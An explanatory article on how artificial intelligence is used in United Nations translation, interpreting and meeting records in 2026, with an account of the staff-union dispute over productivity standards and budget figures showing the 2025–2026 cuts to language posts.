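# Artificial intelligence and staffing in the United Nations language services

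## What do the UN's language services do, and what is the dispute about?

The United Nations language services translate the organization's documents, interpret at its meetings, edit its texts and write its meeting records in the six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Their staff now also work with machine translation, which software now produces using neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots.

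In late November 2026 the UN's spokesperson told reporters that the organisation was adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to make people more efficient, not to eliminate jobs. A week later a member of the language staff in Geneva replied in print that efficiency in the language services means unfilled posts, higher productivity standards (the amount of work each staff member must deliver, usually in words or pages a day) and fewer people responsible for more machine text.

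### The people and their jobs

A UN translator turns a document from one official language into another, normally the translator's own main language. The document may be a draft resolution, a budget, a report on a famine or a government's reply to a human rights committee. Much of the work is finding what the UN has already said. If a report quotes an old resolution, the French translator has to find the official French text and copy it, because even a good new translation would create a second French version of the same legal text.

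A reviser is a senior translator who compares a colleague's translation with the original, corrects it and clears it for issue. Revisers also train newcomers, who learn the house language largely from these corrections. Experienced translators revise some of their own work, which is then issued without a second translator reading it. Correcting other people's drafts was a regular part of UN translation work long before machines produced any of them.

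Editors mostly work on the original text, ideally before the translators start. They check facts and references, bring the text into line with UN style and ask the author what unclear sentences mean. If an editor misses an ambiguity, five translators have to deal with it. Editors also compare the language versions of resolutions to make sure they match.

Delegates may speak in any official language, and interpreters render the speech into the other five while the delegate is still talking. A delegation that prefers another language has to supply its own interpretation or a written text in an official language. A meeting in all six languages normally takes fourteen interpreters, with two each in the English, French, Russian and Spanish booths and three each in the Arabic and Chinese booths. The Arabic and Chinese booths need a third interpreter because they also interpret from those languages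 for colleagues in other booths who do not know them.

The language services also produce written records of meetings, either verbatim or summary. A verbatim record gives the speeches in full and in the first person, with light editing. Specialised verbatim reporters write these for the Security Council and the plenary meetings of the General Assembly. A summary record condenses the discussion and reports it in the third person. Many committees get summary records, which translators usually write as a separate assignment.

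*Official Languages*, an overview page on the United Nations website, also lists terminologists, reference assistants, copy preparers and proofreaders among the organisation's language staff. It describes the UN as one of the world's largest employers of language professionals.

Several hundred of them work for the Department for General Assembly and Conference Management (DGACM), which has conference centres in New York, Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi. Many more work for the UN's regional commissions in Addis Ababa, Bangkok, Beirut and Santiago. DGACM's head, an under-secretary-general in New York, sets policy and standards for the four centres. In Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi, a director-general heads the whole UN office, including conference services, and is responsible for their daily running. A translator in Geneva therefore has local managers who assign documents and set deadlines, but who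 apply policies shared by all four centres. Staff who object to a productivity standard may be dealing with a local manager who did not set it.

### Why all six languages count equally

The General Assembly made Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish official languages in 1946 and added Arabic in 1973. The languages' equal status matters because governments vote on UN texts and afterwards hold one another to the wording. Few governments would accept the English version as the only authoritative one in a dispute.

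A famous case is Security Council resolution 242 of 1967, which called for the withdrawal of Israeli armed forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English has no "the" before "territories", and diplomats have argued ever since over whether it means all of the territories or only some. The French version has "des territoires occupés", which most readers take to mean "from the occupied territories". French grammar makes the English ambiguity hard to reproduce. Negotiators often leave a phrase vague on purpose because it is the only wording both sides will sign, so a translator who clarifies it changes what they agreed to.

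The General Assembly has told the Secretariat to end the disparity between English and the other five languages and to ensure "the full and equitable treatment of all the official languages". The United Nations also cites this mandate for its website standards. The Assembly has repeatedly asked for simultaneous issuance, which means releasing a document in all six languages at the same time. Otherwise, delegates who read English could study a proposal and consult their capitals while delegates who read Arabic or Chinese were still waiting for it.

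Simultaneous issuance means that a document must wait for its slowest language version, even if technology speeds up the others more. Suppose every version used to take equally long, and software then cuts the time for French by a third and the time for Arabic by a tenth. The document comes out only a tenth sooner, although the French translators spend a third fewer hours on it. A manager who counts hours therefore sees a much larger gain than the delegates waiting for the text.

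### The article of 1 December 2026

Naïma Abdellaoui (2026) replied to the spokesperson in *Artificial Intelligence at UN*. Inter Press Service (IPS), a news agency that concentrates on the global South, published the piece under the label "Opinion". It is one staff member's argument, and IPS reporters may not have checked its claims.

Abdellaoui is a reviser in the Arabic Translation Section of the UN Office at Geneva. She is also a staff representative and sits on the executive bureau of the staff union there. Her author page at IPS, Inter Press Service's *Naïma Abdellaoui*, lists earlier articles against what she saw as the treatment of staff as disposable, against moving UN operations to cheaper cities, and for stronger staff representation. So she knows the work at first hand, in a language where she has reason to watch the quality of machine output closely, and she is also a campaigner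 with a stake in the outcome. Her main claims are these:

- AI can displace jobs without a single dismissal. When people retire their posts stay empty, recruitment shrinks, and the remaining staff absorb more work because managers assume that technology will fill the gap. Combined with tighter budgets and UN80, the reform and cost-cutting initiative that the Secretary-General launched in March 2025, AI risks becoming a justification for cuts.
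- DGACM's productivity standards have risen, partly on the strength of gains that it expects from technology. She asks whether anyone has measured those gains independently in all six languages, whether anyone has counted the effort of finding and fixing AI errors, and whether the people who use the tools every day helped to set the new standards.
- Having a human in the loop, that is, a person who checks or approves what the machine produces, guarantees neither quality nor control. It depends on how much time that person has and whether they can reject the output without suffering for it. A translator who validates ever more text under tighter deadlines ends up carrying the blame for systems that they do not control.
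- AI does not perform equally well across the official languages, so a uniform standard can penalise people who work in the weaker ones.
- Translators spend decades learning to keep terminology consistent and to preserve negotiated ambiguity. If newcomers mainly approve machine output, there may be nobody later on who is able to supervise the machines.
- The UN system's new guidance on AI in language services is non-binding. It names the risk to the workforce and attaches no guarantee on staffing or workload.
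- The Secretariat has no genuine collective bargaining, so management alone decides who benefits when work gets faster.
- The UN has not said whether it measures the environmental footprint of the AI systems it adopts. She cites figures from the International Energy Agency: electricity demand from data centres grew 17% in 2025, and consumption by those that focus on AI grew 50%.

Abdellaoui writes that AI can help staff and that many of them already use it. She does not ask the UN to give it up, but she demands conditions on its use, including binding negotiations and a right to reject unreliable output. Until the UN meets these demands, she wants it to reconsider deploying AI wherever jobs, professional integrity or reliability could suffer.

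Her examples come from translation, and she does not discuss interpreters or verbatim reporters separately. She gives no count of vacant posts and no figure for the daily word standard, old or new, so readers cannot tell from her account how large either change has been.

### What the spokesperson said on 24 November

Stéphane Dujarric, the spokesperson for Secretary-General António Guterres, holds a regular noon press briefing in New York. AI was already in the news at the UN that day. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres had addressed the Security Council about AI, discussing weapons, falsehoods and holding companies accountable for the AI systems they build.

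Thalif Deen's news report *Artificial Intelligence at the UN* (2026) gives the fullest press account of Dujarric's remarks. IPS published it on 30 November, the day before Abdellaoui's article, which has a nearly identical title. Deen reports the exchange in this order.

Dujarric first answered a question about AI. He said that the UN had integrated it into a number of its processes to make people more efficient in their jobs, not to eliminate those jobs. The UN used it in analysis and translation, he said, "but always, always with a human in the loop". He added that the UN, like everyone else, was still working out how best to use AI, and that it had been especially helpful with the mass of data the UN produces.

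Dujarric was then asked about the impact on UN staff. He answered that there were efficiencies and that, as the reporters knew, a staff cut of about 20% had gone through the year before, but that the UN's aim in using AI was to make the organisation more efficient and do the job better. He added that technology had led to the elimination of posts throughout its adoption, "whether in newsrooms or whether in the organization".

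In this account, he never said that AI had caused the 20% cut or made it possible. He did mention the cut in an answer about AI's effect on staff, right after the word "efficiencies", so a listener could fairly infer a connection. However, the phrase "But again" reads more naturally as a return from the cut to what AI is for.

Abdellaoui compresses this, reporting in one sentence that Dujarric, "pressed again", acknowledged the staff cut and also that technology "has led to elimination of posts". A reader who has only her version could easily conclude that he blamed technology for the 20% cut. In Deen's version, the remark about posts concerns technology in general, starting with newsrooms and then extending to "the organization". UN officials use that term for the UN, so he was probably conceding that technology had at some point eliminated some posts there too.

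Neither writer quotes the exact questions, which would help in interpreting Dujarric's answer. Abdellaoui describes the first one as asking whether AI was replacing UN personnel, while Deen writes only that it was about AI. If the follow-up asked whether AI had led to job cuts, then an answer that mentions efficiencies and a 20% cut is a partial yes. If it asked more generally how staff were faring, Dujarric may simply have brought up the biggest thing that had happened to them.

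His exact words are also in some doubt. Deen puts the sentence about the cut outside quotation marks, while Abdellaoui quotes part of it and links to a UN transcript site. Speech-recognition software produces the site's transcripts, which carry a notice that they are not official records. One example is the United Nations' *Noon Briefing by Stéphane Dujarric, Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026), the transcript for 1 July, which also gives the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's first name as "Joshua" and, apparently, as "Yasha". A "but" or an "again" in such a transcript is therefore weak evidence of what he said.

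### Aims and effects

Dujarric was talking about the aim of using AI, and Abdellaoui is writing about its effects, so both could be right. An organisation can adopt a tool with no wish to cut staff, run short of cash, leave posts empty to save money, and then rely on the tool to get its documents out. In that case the cash shortage caused the vacancies, and AI made them easier to bear or to defend. But managers might also agree to leave a translation post empty because they expect software to cover the work, and then AI is part of the cause, whatever anyone's aim was. Abdellaoui describes something close to a cause when she writes that staff absorb more work on the assumption that technology will fill the gap, and an excuse when she writes that AI "risks becoming a justification for cuts".

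Posts are still under pressure after last year's cut. In October 2026 Guterres proposed a regular budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, 1.2% below the 2026 level. The proposal includes further UN80 cuts and would abolish or downgrade some posts, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026), a reprint from the UN's news service.

The opinions of the other people Deen interviewed do not split neatly between management and staff. Ian Richards, president of the staff union in Geneva, told him that almost everyone at the UN uses AI, that many supervisors now expect it, and that it makes staff more productive without necessarily replacing them. He complained that the UN gives its people too little help with it. Staff pay for their own subscriptions, he said, and because the IT department has banned platforms such as Claude and Gemini, they break the rules to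 do their jobs. He also said that AI had not made up for the harm the UN80 job cuts had done to the UN's work.

Palitha Kohona, a former chief of the UN's Treaty Section and later an ambassador of Sri Lanka, was far more enthusiastic. He told Deen that machines take no long lunch breaks and need no child care, and that judicious use of them might rescue an organisation short of money. He assumed that many staff would become redundant. Kohona is therefore closer to Abdellaoui than to Dujarric on whether AI will eliminate posts, but he thinks the UN should plan carefully for this and go ahead.

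## How is AI used in UN translation, interpreting and meeting records?

Machine translation supplies only some of the text of a translated UN document. Other software retrieves sentences that people have translated before, looks up official terms and preserves the layout. In a hypothetical case, a Secretariat department writes an 8,000-word English-language report on drought for a committee that will discuss it on 5 October.

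### One report from submission to release

Under the usual timetable, the department must submit the report by 27 July, ten weeks before the meeting. The language services then have four weeks to process it, so that delegates have it in all six languages by 24 August, six weeks before they meet. The UN calls this the 10-4-6 time frame. Some reports follow a shorter timetable, but the language services still have four weeks to process them.

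DGACM plans and tracks this traffic in a system called gDoc, which records each document's due date and progress. A planner decides what to do if the report arrives late or exceeds the word limit, normally 8,500 words for a Secretariat report. Managers also decide whether to have staff translate it or send it to contractual translation, which the UN buys from outside firms or freelancers.

An editor then opens the report in eLUNa, a web application the UN built for its language staff. eLUNa is the core of gText, a project that gives the same language tools to staff and contractual translators at all four conference centres and in the regional commissions. If the report gives two different figures for the same harvest, the editor has to ask the author which is right. The editor's changes reach the translators as tracked changes, according to the United Nations' *gText* page, so editing and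 translation can overlap. This saves time, but the editor may rewrite a sentence that a translator has already finished.

For the translators, eLUNa divides the English text into segments, mostly sentences, and compares each one with a translation memory, a database of past sentences and their human translations. Suppose the report contains the sentence "Requests the Secretary-General to report to the General Assembly at its eighty-first session", and the memory holds the same sentence with "eightieth". A simple way to score the match is to calculate the share of words that are unchanged, which here is 12 of 13, or about 92%. The French translator can keep the old translation and change only the session number.

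Software can measure how similar two sentences are, but the translator has to judge whether the old translation fits the new text. A quotation from a resolution has to keep the official wording, but the same English words in the department's own prose may mean something slightly different. eLUNa therefore links to earlier documents, shown in two languages side by side, and a separate tool, eLUNa Search, finds past uses of a phrase and shows how translators translated it.

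Terms come from UNTERM, the UN's terminology database, which holds hundreds of thousands of entries in the six official languages and also covers German and Portuguese. eLUNa recognises these terms in the English text and shows the translator the approved equivalents. Terminologists choose the equivalents, and users can send them corrections. The database is most useful when usage changes. Turkey asked the UN in 2022 to call it Türkiye, and a terminology database can reflect such a change the same day, whereas the decades of documents used to train a translation system contain the old name far more often.

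Machine translation is used for sentences that the translation memory cannot supply. eLUNa can insert a machine draft by default, or the translator can request one for a single segment. The translator then either corrects the draft until it is fit for use, which is called post-editing, or discards it and starts again. If the drought report warns that farmers may lose "cover", the translator has to work out whether this means insurance or vegetation, because a machine draft can read well even with the wrong meaning.

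Revisers work in the same application. They have to notice, for instance, whether a phrase the author left vague has become precise in Arabic or Russian. When experienced translators revise their own work, the person who post-edited the machine draft is also the last to check it.

eLUNa preserves the formatting of the original, which spares staff from rebuilding tables and footnotes in five languages. Proofreaders and text-processing staff check the finished pages, and DGACM releases the six versions together in the UN's online document archive. General Assembly resolutions can go through one more tool, eLUNa Converter, which labels their paragraphs, session numbers and adoption dates so that other software can read them.

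Time saved in this process may owe little to machine translation. An annual report that repeats much of last year's text goes quickly because the translation memory supplies the repeated sentences, and translation memories long predate current AI tools. A first report on a new subject has few matches in the memory, so it depends much more on machine drafts and on the translator. A manager who credits AI with the whole change in output over the past decade would be including the effects of other tools.

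### How the software learned UN language

Translators brought machine translation into the UN. Around 2010, some of them in New York were trying Google's and Microsoft's public systems on their own initiative, and found that the output for certain recurrent documents was good enough to post-edit. The Spanish service led the effort to get the UN its own system, Tapta4UN, and the other language services soon wanted it too. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva that had experience translating patents by machine, helped build it.

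The UN had an unusually good stock of material for training translation systems. Its translators had spent decades producing the same documents in six languages, in a consistent style and on a limited range of subjects. *MultiUN* (Eisele and Chen, 2010) describes how UN documents were collected from the web and matched sentence by sentence, yielding about 300 million words in each language. The UN later released its own collection, the United Nations Parallel Corpus, which contains documents from 1990 to 2014 and has about eleven million lines that correspond in all six languages.

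Translation systems are trained on pairs of sentences, so each document's sentences must be aligned with their translations before training. A program matches sentences in the English and French versions of a document by their order, length and vocabulary. When a translator has split one English sentence into two French ones, the program has to match the English sentence with both. If the alignment is off by a sentence, the system is trained to treat unrelated sentences as translations of each other.

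Tapta4UN began as a statistical system. Such a system counts how often a phrase in one language appears opposite a phrase in the other, then assembles a translation from the likeliest pieces, with a second set of statistics to favour sequences that read like normal French or Spanish. A neural system does not keep a table of phrases. It turns the words of the source sentence into lists of numbers, passes them through layers of adjustable calculations, and produces the translation one word or word fragment at a time. For a source sentence x and a translation y with the words y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole translation is

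P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next word, given the source sentence and the words so far. Security Council resolutions often end with "Decides to remain seized of the matter", in French "Décide de rester saisi de la question". During training, the network receives the English and "Décide de rester", and must predict the next word. If it gives "saisi" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. The training program then adjusts the network's calculations slightly to make "saisi" more probable. From millions of sentence pairs, each with dozens of such predictions, the network learns the UN's set phrases and a good deal of French grammar.

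The same example shows a weakness of systems that translate one sentence at a time. In a General Assembly resolution the word must be "saisie", because "Assemblée" is feminine and "Conseil" is masculine. The name of the body appears at the top of the resolution, many paragraphs earlier, so the system translates the sentence without it and tends to use the form that was most common in training. Large language models can process much longer stretches of text, and users can give them instructions and a list of terms, so they can avoid this mistake. But they too generate a new sentence each time. A neural system may happen to reproduce the official wording of an old resolution, but only a search of the original can confirm that it has.

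In 2016 the computer scientist Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt and two colleagues trained statistical and neural systems on the Parallel Corpus and compared them in all thirty directions between the six languages. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with a human one. The neural systems did as well or better in nearly every direction, and their lead was largest, at roughly seven to nine points out of 100, when one of the languages was Chinese. The results were strong evidence for switching to neural systems but much weaker evidence that the drafts were safe to issue, because changing "shall" to "should" barely lowers a BLEU score but matters a lot in a treaty.

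### Which systems does the UN use now?

The United Nations page on gText names one translation engine, Tapta4UN, and describes it as statistical. That description is certainly old, because the same page calls neural translation newly developed and promising. WIPO moved its translation software to neural networks in 2016, so Tapta4UN, which it built with DGACM, has very probably changed as well. But the page does not identify any neural engine or large language model in eLUNa, and Dujarric named no product in the remarks on translation that Abdellaoui quotes.

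This leaves open whether a UN translator in 2026 is post-editing the output of a WIPO network trained on UN documents, a commercial language model, or both. The difference matters for the argument about productivity, because a test of the old engine in French would be weak evidence of how a new one performs in Arabic. A standard based on expected gains therefore needs to specify the software. Some use may also be unofficial, if Richards is right that UN staff pay for chatbots that their IT department has banned.

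UN agencies choose their own translation tools and rules. The World Meteorological Organization also uses eLUNa, with databases of its own past translations and machine translation for new segments, according to its *eLUNa Access*. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the rules depend on the purpose of the text and the contract for the tool. *Internal facing* (2026), an entry in WHO's guidance on AI, allows staff to use AI translation tools covered by a WHO enterprise agreement for intranet pages, training materials and internal emails. They should add a disclaimer if only AI has translated the text. For tools without such an agreement, the entry requires review and approval by WHO's translation team, giving governing-body documents, official communications and publications as examples.

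The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024) listed automated translation among the ways agencies were already using AI. It also warned that agencies working separately could duplicate one another's efforts. The board brings together the heads of UN organisations, which run their own budgets and can choose which tools to buy or build. A statement that "the UN" uses a certain model may therefore be true of only some agencies.

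### Transcripts and meeting records

The UN has two speech recognition systems in public use. The older one is FAST (Fully Automated Speech-to-Text), which conference staff in Geneva developed with WIPO over about five years. They trained a neural network on thousands of hours of speech with matching text. FAST can produce a draft transcript of a three-hour meeting in under fifteen minutes, according to *Fully Automated Speech-to-Text FAST goes multilingual*, an undated article by a project member in UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants. The transcripts appear next to the recordings of public meetings, and users can search for a word and jump to the moment when someone said it.

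According to the article, FAST had been in use in English for more than three years, and French and Spanish versions had followed in 2022. The Arabic, Chinese and Russian versions had been in testing since September 2023, so speakers of those official languages had to wait longer for a working service. All six versions may be in use by now.

Speech recognisers work best when a native speaker reads slowly into a good microphone, but few UN meetings offer those conditions. To test FAST fairly, the team made recordings with UN vocabulary, fast delivery, background noise, non-native and older speakers, and sudden changes of language. It also included plenty of women's voices in the training material, because a network trained on few of them makes more mistakes with women's speech. In the team's tests, FAST beat the systems of Google, Microsoft and Amazon in English and French, but still had trouble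 with acronyms, unfamiliar names and punctuation.

UN Transcripts, the website that carries the transcript of Dujarric's briefing, is newer and broader. It covers public meetings of the Security Council, the General Assembly, the Human Rights Council and other bodies, and is still a public preview. Speech-recognition software transcribes the original sound and each interpretation channel separately. A second model then tries to identify the speakers, using clues such as the chair's introductions and any list of participants. Software also assigns topics to each meeting. The data for one General Assembly meeting includes an identifier containing the name of Universal 3.5 Pro, a model from the American company AssemblyAI, so at least some of the transcripts seem to come from a commercial product. The site matches the model to the language and may use others too.

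The site does not use machine translation. When a Chinese delegate speaks, the French transcript is a software transcription of what the French interpreter said. An odd sentence may be an error by the interpreter or by the software, and a reader has to listen to the recording to find out which.

The official records still need verbatim reporters, who check names and quotations and listen again to unclear passages. A machine transcript could save them much of the typing. The United Nations describes a drafting tool for these reporters, eLUNa VRS, that detects terms, document symbols and repeated passages. It calls the tool a prototype, but the page is undated, so this may no longer be accurate.

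Unofficial transcripts are useful partly because official records are slow. A Plus for Peace, a Swiss website about the Security Council, counts about 600 hours of Council meetings in 2023 and notes that the official records can take several weeks to appear. The site published AI-generated reports on ten selected meetings, along with a chatbot. A journalist who needs an ambassador's words within the hour will use whatever transcript is available, so errors in an AI-generated one may be published long before the official record appears.

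Live captions are harder to get right because a deaf delegate needs the words within seconds, which leaves no time to correct them. A searchable transcript that arrives fifteen minutes after the meeting helps with research but does not let that delegate take part in the discussion.

### Interpreting by machine

An AI interpreting system usually joins three programs. Speech recognition turns the speech into text, machine translation turns that text into another language, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Mistakes accumulate from one program to the next. If the first program gets 95 sentences in 100 right, and the second correctly translates 95% of those, only about 90 are correct after both steps. If the first program writes "fifty" when the delegate said "fifteen", the second will translate "fifty", because it receives only the text and not the recording.

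WHO has tried AI interpreting, and its *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025) explains how it chose a provider. WHO excluded platforms that did not cover its six official languages, which are the same as the UN's, and left out Interprefy because the World Trade Organization had recently assessed it. That left KUDO and Wordly. KUDO did not answer WHO's request for a test, while Wordly answered quickly. The consultants reviewing WHO's language services also considered Wordly the top provider of AI interpreting. Another international organisation later tested KUDO.

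These trials tested individual products, and their results apply only to the versions and kinds of meeting tested. An AI voice might be good enough for an internal webinar that would otherwise have no interpretation. Using one in a negotiation is much riskier, because delegates respond to what they have just heard and may make a concession before anyone checks the recording.

Official UN meetings still rely on human interpreters. When the Committee on Conferences, a group of 21 member states that oversees the UN's meetings, discussed language services in September 2025, one representative of an unnamed country wanted DGACM to monitor the quality of interpretation more closely and train its interpreters more (United Nations, *Report of the Committee on Conferences for 2025*, 2025).

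### Why the UN wants these tools

DGACM explained its plans for AI in April 2025, in the United Nations' *Projet de budget-programme pour 2026* (2025), the French version of the UN's budget proposal. It expected new technologies, including AI, to improve efficiency, for example by automating workflows and making products and services better suited to people with disabilities. It planned to use AI tools to make publications more accessible, and to revise job profiles as working methods changed. Even with these tools, it planned to bring in temporary interpreters, translators and editors to meet the growing demand it expected for meetings and documents.

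Some governments want the UN to make more use of AI. In the Committee on Conferences, one representative thought that AI could help with planning, translation and accessibility, and another was particularly interested in pilot projects, linking them to the UN's search for efficiencies. A third insisted that any new platform must treat the six official languages equally. Staff also want AI tools, and *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies were trying to keep up with their requests while money was getting tighter. At one agency, staff were designing a translation tool with refugees who speak a minority language, where AI might provide translation that had been scarce or unavailable.

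Consistency is the benefit that follows most directly from how eLUNa works. When several translators share a long report, the translation memory and UNTERM help them use the same terms for the same things. The gText page says there are time savings too, but gives no measurement of either benefit.

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the pattern of conferences (A/80/94) Supplementary information* (2025) shows the percentage of documents issued on time at each conference centre. It also shows how often the language services met their own four-week deadline for documents that arrived on time and within the word limit.

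| Conference centre | Issued on time, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Processed within four weeks, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 94% | 91% | 93% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Geneva | 94% | 93% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vienna | 85% | 98% | 86% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| Nairobi | 71% | 73% | 67% | 86% | 84% | 74% |

Faster translation could hardly improve these numbers in New York and Geneva. In 2024, New York issued 107 documents late, but only two of the 1,361 that had arrived on time and within the limit were issued late. Nearly all the delays there seem to have started with the documents' authors. The Secretary-General's Executive Office submitted only four of its ten documents to New York on time that year.

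Software can do little about such delays. Documents that missed their deadline in Geneva in 2024 arrived 22 days late on average. For a report on the 10-4-6 time frame, that leaves the language services about six days instead of four weeks. Even if they worked twice as fast, they would miss the official date by more than a week. The extra speed would still get the report to delegates sooner, but it would not change the percentage in the table.

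Vienna and Nairobi have more room for improvement, although both handle so few documents that a few late ones can change their percentages a lot. Nairobi processed 75 of 102 documents within four weeks in 2024, and its rate had fallen by twelve percentage points in two years. Since gText supplies the same tools to all four centres, the gap between Nairobi and Geneva is probably due more to staffing, workload or the kind of documents than to software. The figures end before the 2025 staff cut, so they cannot show whether newer AI has kept documents on time with fewer people.

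## Have the language services shrunk, and is AI the cause?

The language services have shrunk. DGACM, the department that holds their budget, had 1,586 posts in 2025 and has about 1,300 in 2026. Before that cut, it had already left many language posts empty and halved its spending on temporary translators. UN officials and member states mostly attribute this to a lack of money. There is little evidence that AI caused the losses, although it may become the reason some posts are never restored.

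### How a language service loses people

A post is a position that the General Assembly has authorised in the budget, whether or not anyone holds it. Suppose a French translation section has 20 posts, three of them vacant, and brings in two freelancers on short contracts for the busy autumn session, so 19 people are translating. If the money for freelancers runs out, 17 people are left, but the section still has 20 posts. If the Assembly then abolishes the three vacant posts, the section loses 15% of its posts but still has 17 translators. Managers can also send some documents to an outside firm, in which case the UN employs fewer translators but may pay for just as much translation.

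An abolished post is harder to restore than a vacant one is to fill. Managers can fill a vacant post as soon as they have the cash and permission to recruit, but they have to persuade the Assembly to re-create an abolished one. Vacancy rates can also mislead, because abolishing vacant posts lowers the rate without anyone being hired. The French section's rate fell from 15% to zero this way.

### The posts that disappeared

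In April 2025 Guterres proposed a 2026 budget that left DGACM's posts almost unchanged. It would cut seven posts in the General Service category, which includes clerical and text-processing staff, and keep all 1,007 in the Professional category, which includes the translators, revisers, interpreters, editors and verbatim reporters.

The Secretariat then began a much tougher review in May. In September Guterres replaced his April figures with those in the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), which cut 2,681 regular-budget posts (18.8%) across the Secretariat. The figures for DGACM, which cover all four conference centres, changed as follows.

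| DGACM, regular budget | Approved for 2025 | April proposal for 2026 | September revision for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,586 | 1,579 | 1,301 |
| Professional and higher | 1,007 | 1,007 | 876 |
| General Service and related | 579 | 572 | 425 |
| Cost of posts | $298.4m | $297.6m | $252.8m |
| Other staff costs | $52.7m | $42.8m | $26.4m |
| Contractual services | $16.2m | $22.6m | $18.0m |
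| Total budget | $401.0m | $397.2m | $326.5m |

Between April and September, DGACM lost 278 posts. It abolished 255, and the other 23 moved to another department along with their administrative work. DGACM also employs planners, committee secretaries and protocol officers, so not all of the 255 were language posts. At most 126 were for translators, interpreters, editors or verbatim reporters, since only that many were in the Professional category.

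Revisers seem to have been cut at about the same rate as other translators. In UN translation, a P-4 is usually a reviser and a P-5 a senior reviser, while most other translators are at P-3. DGACM abolished 13% of its P-4 and P-5 posts and 12% of its P-3 posts. These grades also include interpreters and other staff, so the comparison is rough. General Service staff lost a much larger share of their posts, 23%.

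The budget heading "Other staff costs" covers temporary staff. The April proposal cut it by 18.8%, and by September it was down to half the 2025 figure. Counts of posts don't include this cut, but it affects freelancers, such as an interpreter who used to work at the UN for three months a year.

By contrast, the April proposal raised contractual services by $6.4 million, or 39.3%. In UN budgets this heading covers other bought-in services, such as software support, as well as outside translation, so the increase doesn't necessarily show a plan to replace staff with outside translators. The four centres together spent $4.7 million on contractual translation in 2024, so putting the whole increase there would have more than doubled the outsourcing. Much of it was probably for something else. A breakdown of the heading would show whether that was software, which would mean some money was moving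 from people to tools. By September most of the proposed increase had been dropped, leaving the heading 11% above its 2025 level.

The revised figures then went to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), which reviews UN budget proposals for the General Assembly. It approved them section by section with minor adjustments, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80* (2025). The Assembly adopted a $3.45 billion budget on 30 December after heated argument over the staff reductions and other issues, according to *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank.

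Member states did save a few language posts. The United Nations' draft resolution of 28 December, *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), keeps a vacant text-processing post in the Russian translation service in New York. It also keeps a Chinese translator's post at the regional commission in Bangkok, which was occupied at the time and is outside DGACM. With the Russian post, DGACM would have 1,302 posts, subject to the ACABQ's adjustments.

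Some of the remaining posts may be unfunded, because the Assembly based the 2026 budget on the assumption that 10.3% of Professional posts and 4.9% of General Service posts would be vacant. These rates are averages for the whole Secretariat. If DGACM's vacancy rate matches the average, about 90 of its 876 Professional posts are unfunded this year.

The 2026 cut will not take full effect until 2027, because DGACM was to lose 27 of its posts partway through 2026. The United Nations estimated that their absence would save another $2.5 million in 2027. Any new cuts from Guterres's proposal for 2027 would be in addition to this.

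### Vacancies and temporary staff before the cut

Most of these decisions came in 2025, but the language services were already losing people in 2024. The next table uses figures from the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the pattern of conferences* (2025). The vacancy figures are for 31 December 2024, and the other rows compare 2023 with 2024.

| | New York | Geneva | Vienna | Nairobi |
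|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant translation posts | 79 (23%) | 17 (10%) | 7 (16%) | 1 (6%) |
| Vacant interpretation posts | 13 (10%) | 8 (8%) | 3 (11%) | 6 (32%) |
| Temporary translators | $3.3m → $2.0m | $5.9m → $2.8m | $1.2m → $0.6m | $0.6m → $0.2m |
| Temporary interpreters | $4.1m → $3.2m | $4.6m → $2.6m | $2.6m → $1.6m | $1.8m → $1.3m |
| Contractual translation | $2.1m → $1.0m | $3.1m → $3.1m | $0.7m → $0.4m | $0.8m → $0.2m |
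| Words translated | 125.4m → 108.0m | 84.5m → 84.1m | 22.2m → 21.9m | 10.8m → 8.2m |

Contractors did not take over the work of the missing staff in 2024. Spending on contractual translation fell by 30% across the four centres, holding steady only in Geneva. Spending on temporary translators fell by half, and New York also halved its spending on temporary verbatim reporters. The UN was saving on both its own staff and outside help, as one would expect of an organisation short of cash.

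New York's translation services had 79 vacancies, about three quarters of all the vacant translation posts. Nearly one in four posts there was empty, compared with 10% in Geneva, where Abdellaoui works. Her remark that posts stay empty when people retire therefore applied even more to New York.

At the end of 2024, 146 language posts were vacant, including those for interpreters, editors and verbatim reporters. DGACM abolished 126 Professional posts a year later, so it could have had enough vacancies to make the whole Professional cut without dismissing anyone. The cut probably did not fall only on vacant posts, because people leave and arrive during the year, and a vacant post is not always one that a service can spare. Some staff may also have left by agreement under an early separation programme that the UN ran in 2025.

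A vacant post can nevertheless end up being abolished. In the December draft, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to review the posts still vacant and justify keeping them, change them or propose their abolition. A translation chief who could not recruit for two years because cash was short then has to explain why the section needs a post it has managed without.

### The cash shortage

The UN depends on dues from its member states. When some of them pay late or only in part, it doesn't have enough cash to spend all that the Assembly has approved, so the Secretariat has to spend less than its budget. People at the UN call this the liquidity crisis. DGACM has few ways to cut spending without affecting staff, since posts and other staff costs made up 88% of its budget in 2025.

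The vacant posts have a documented cause, which is the Secretary-General's response to the liquidity situation. In a draft resolution that the Committee on Conferences recommended to the Assembly in September 2025, printed with the committee's report, member states note with concern how this response has affected multilingual services, including recruitment for vacant posts in the six official language services. They urge governments to pay on time and in full. During the session, one representative also asked which of its obligations on multilingualism the Secretariat could no longer meet for lack of funds.

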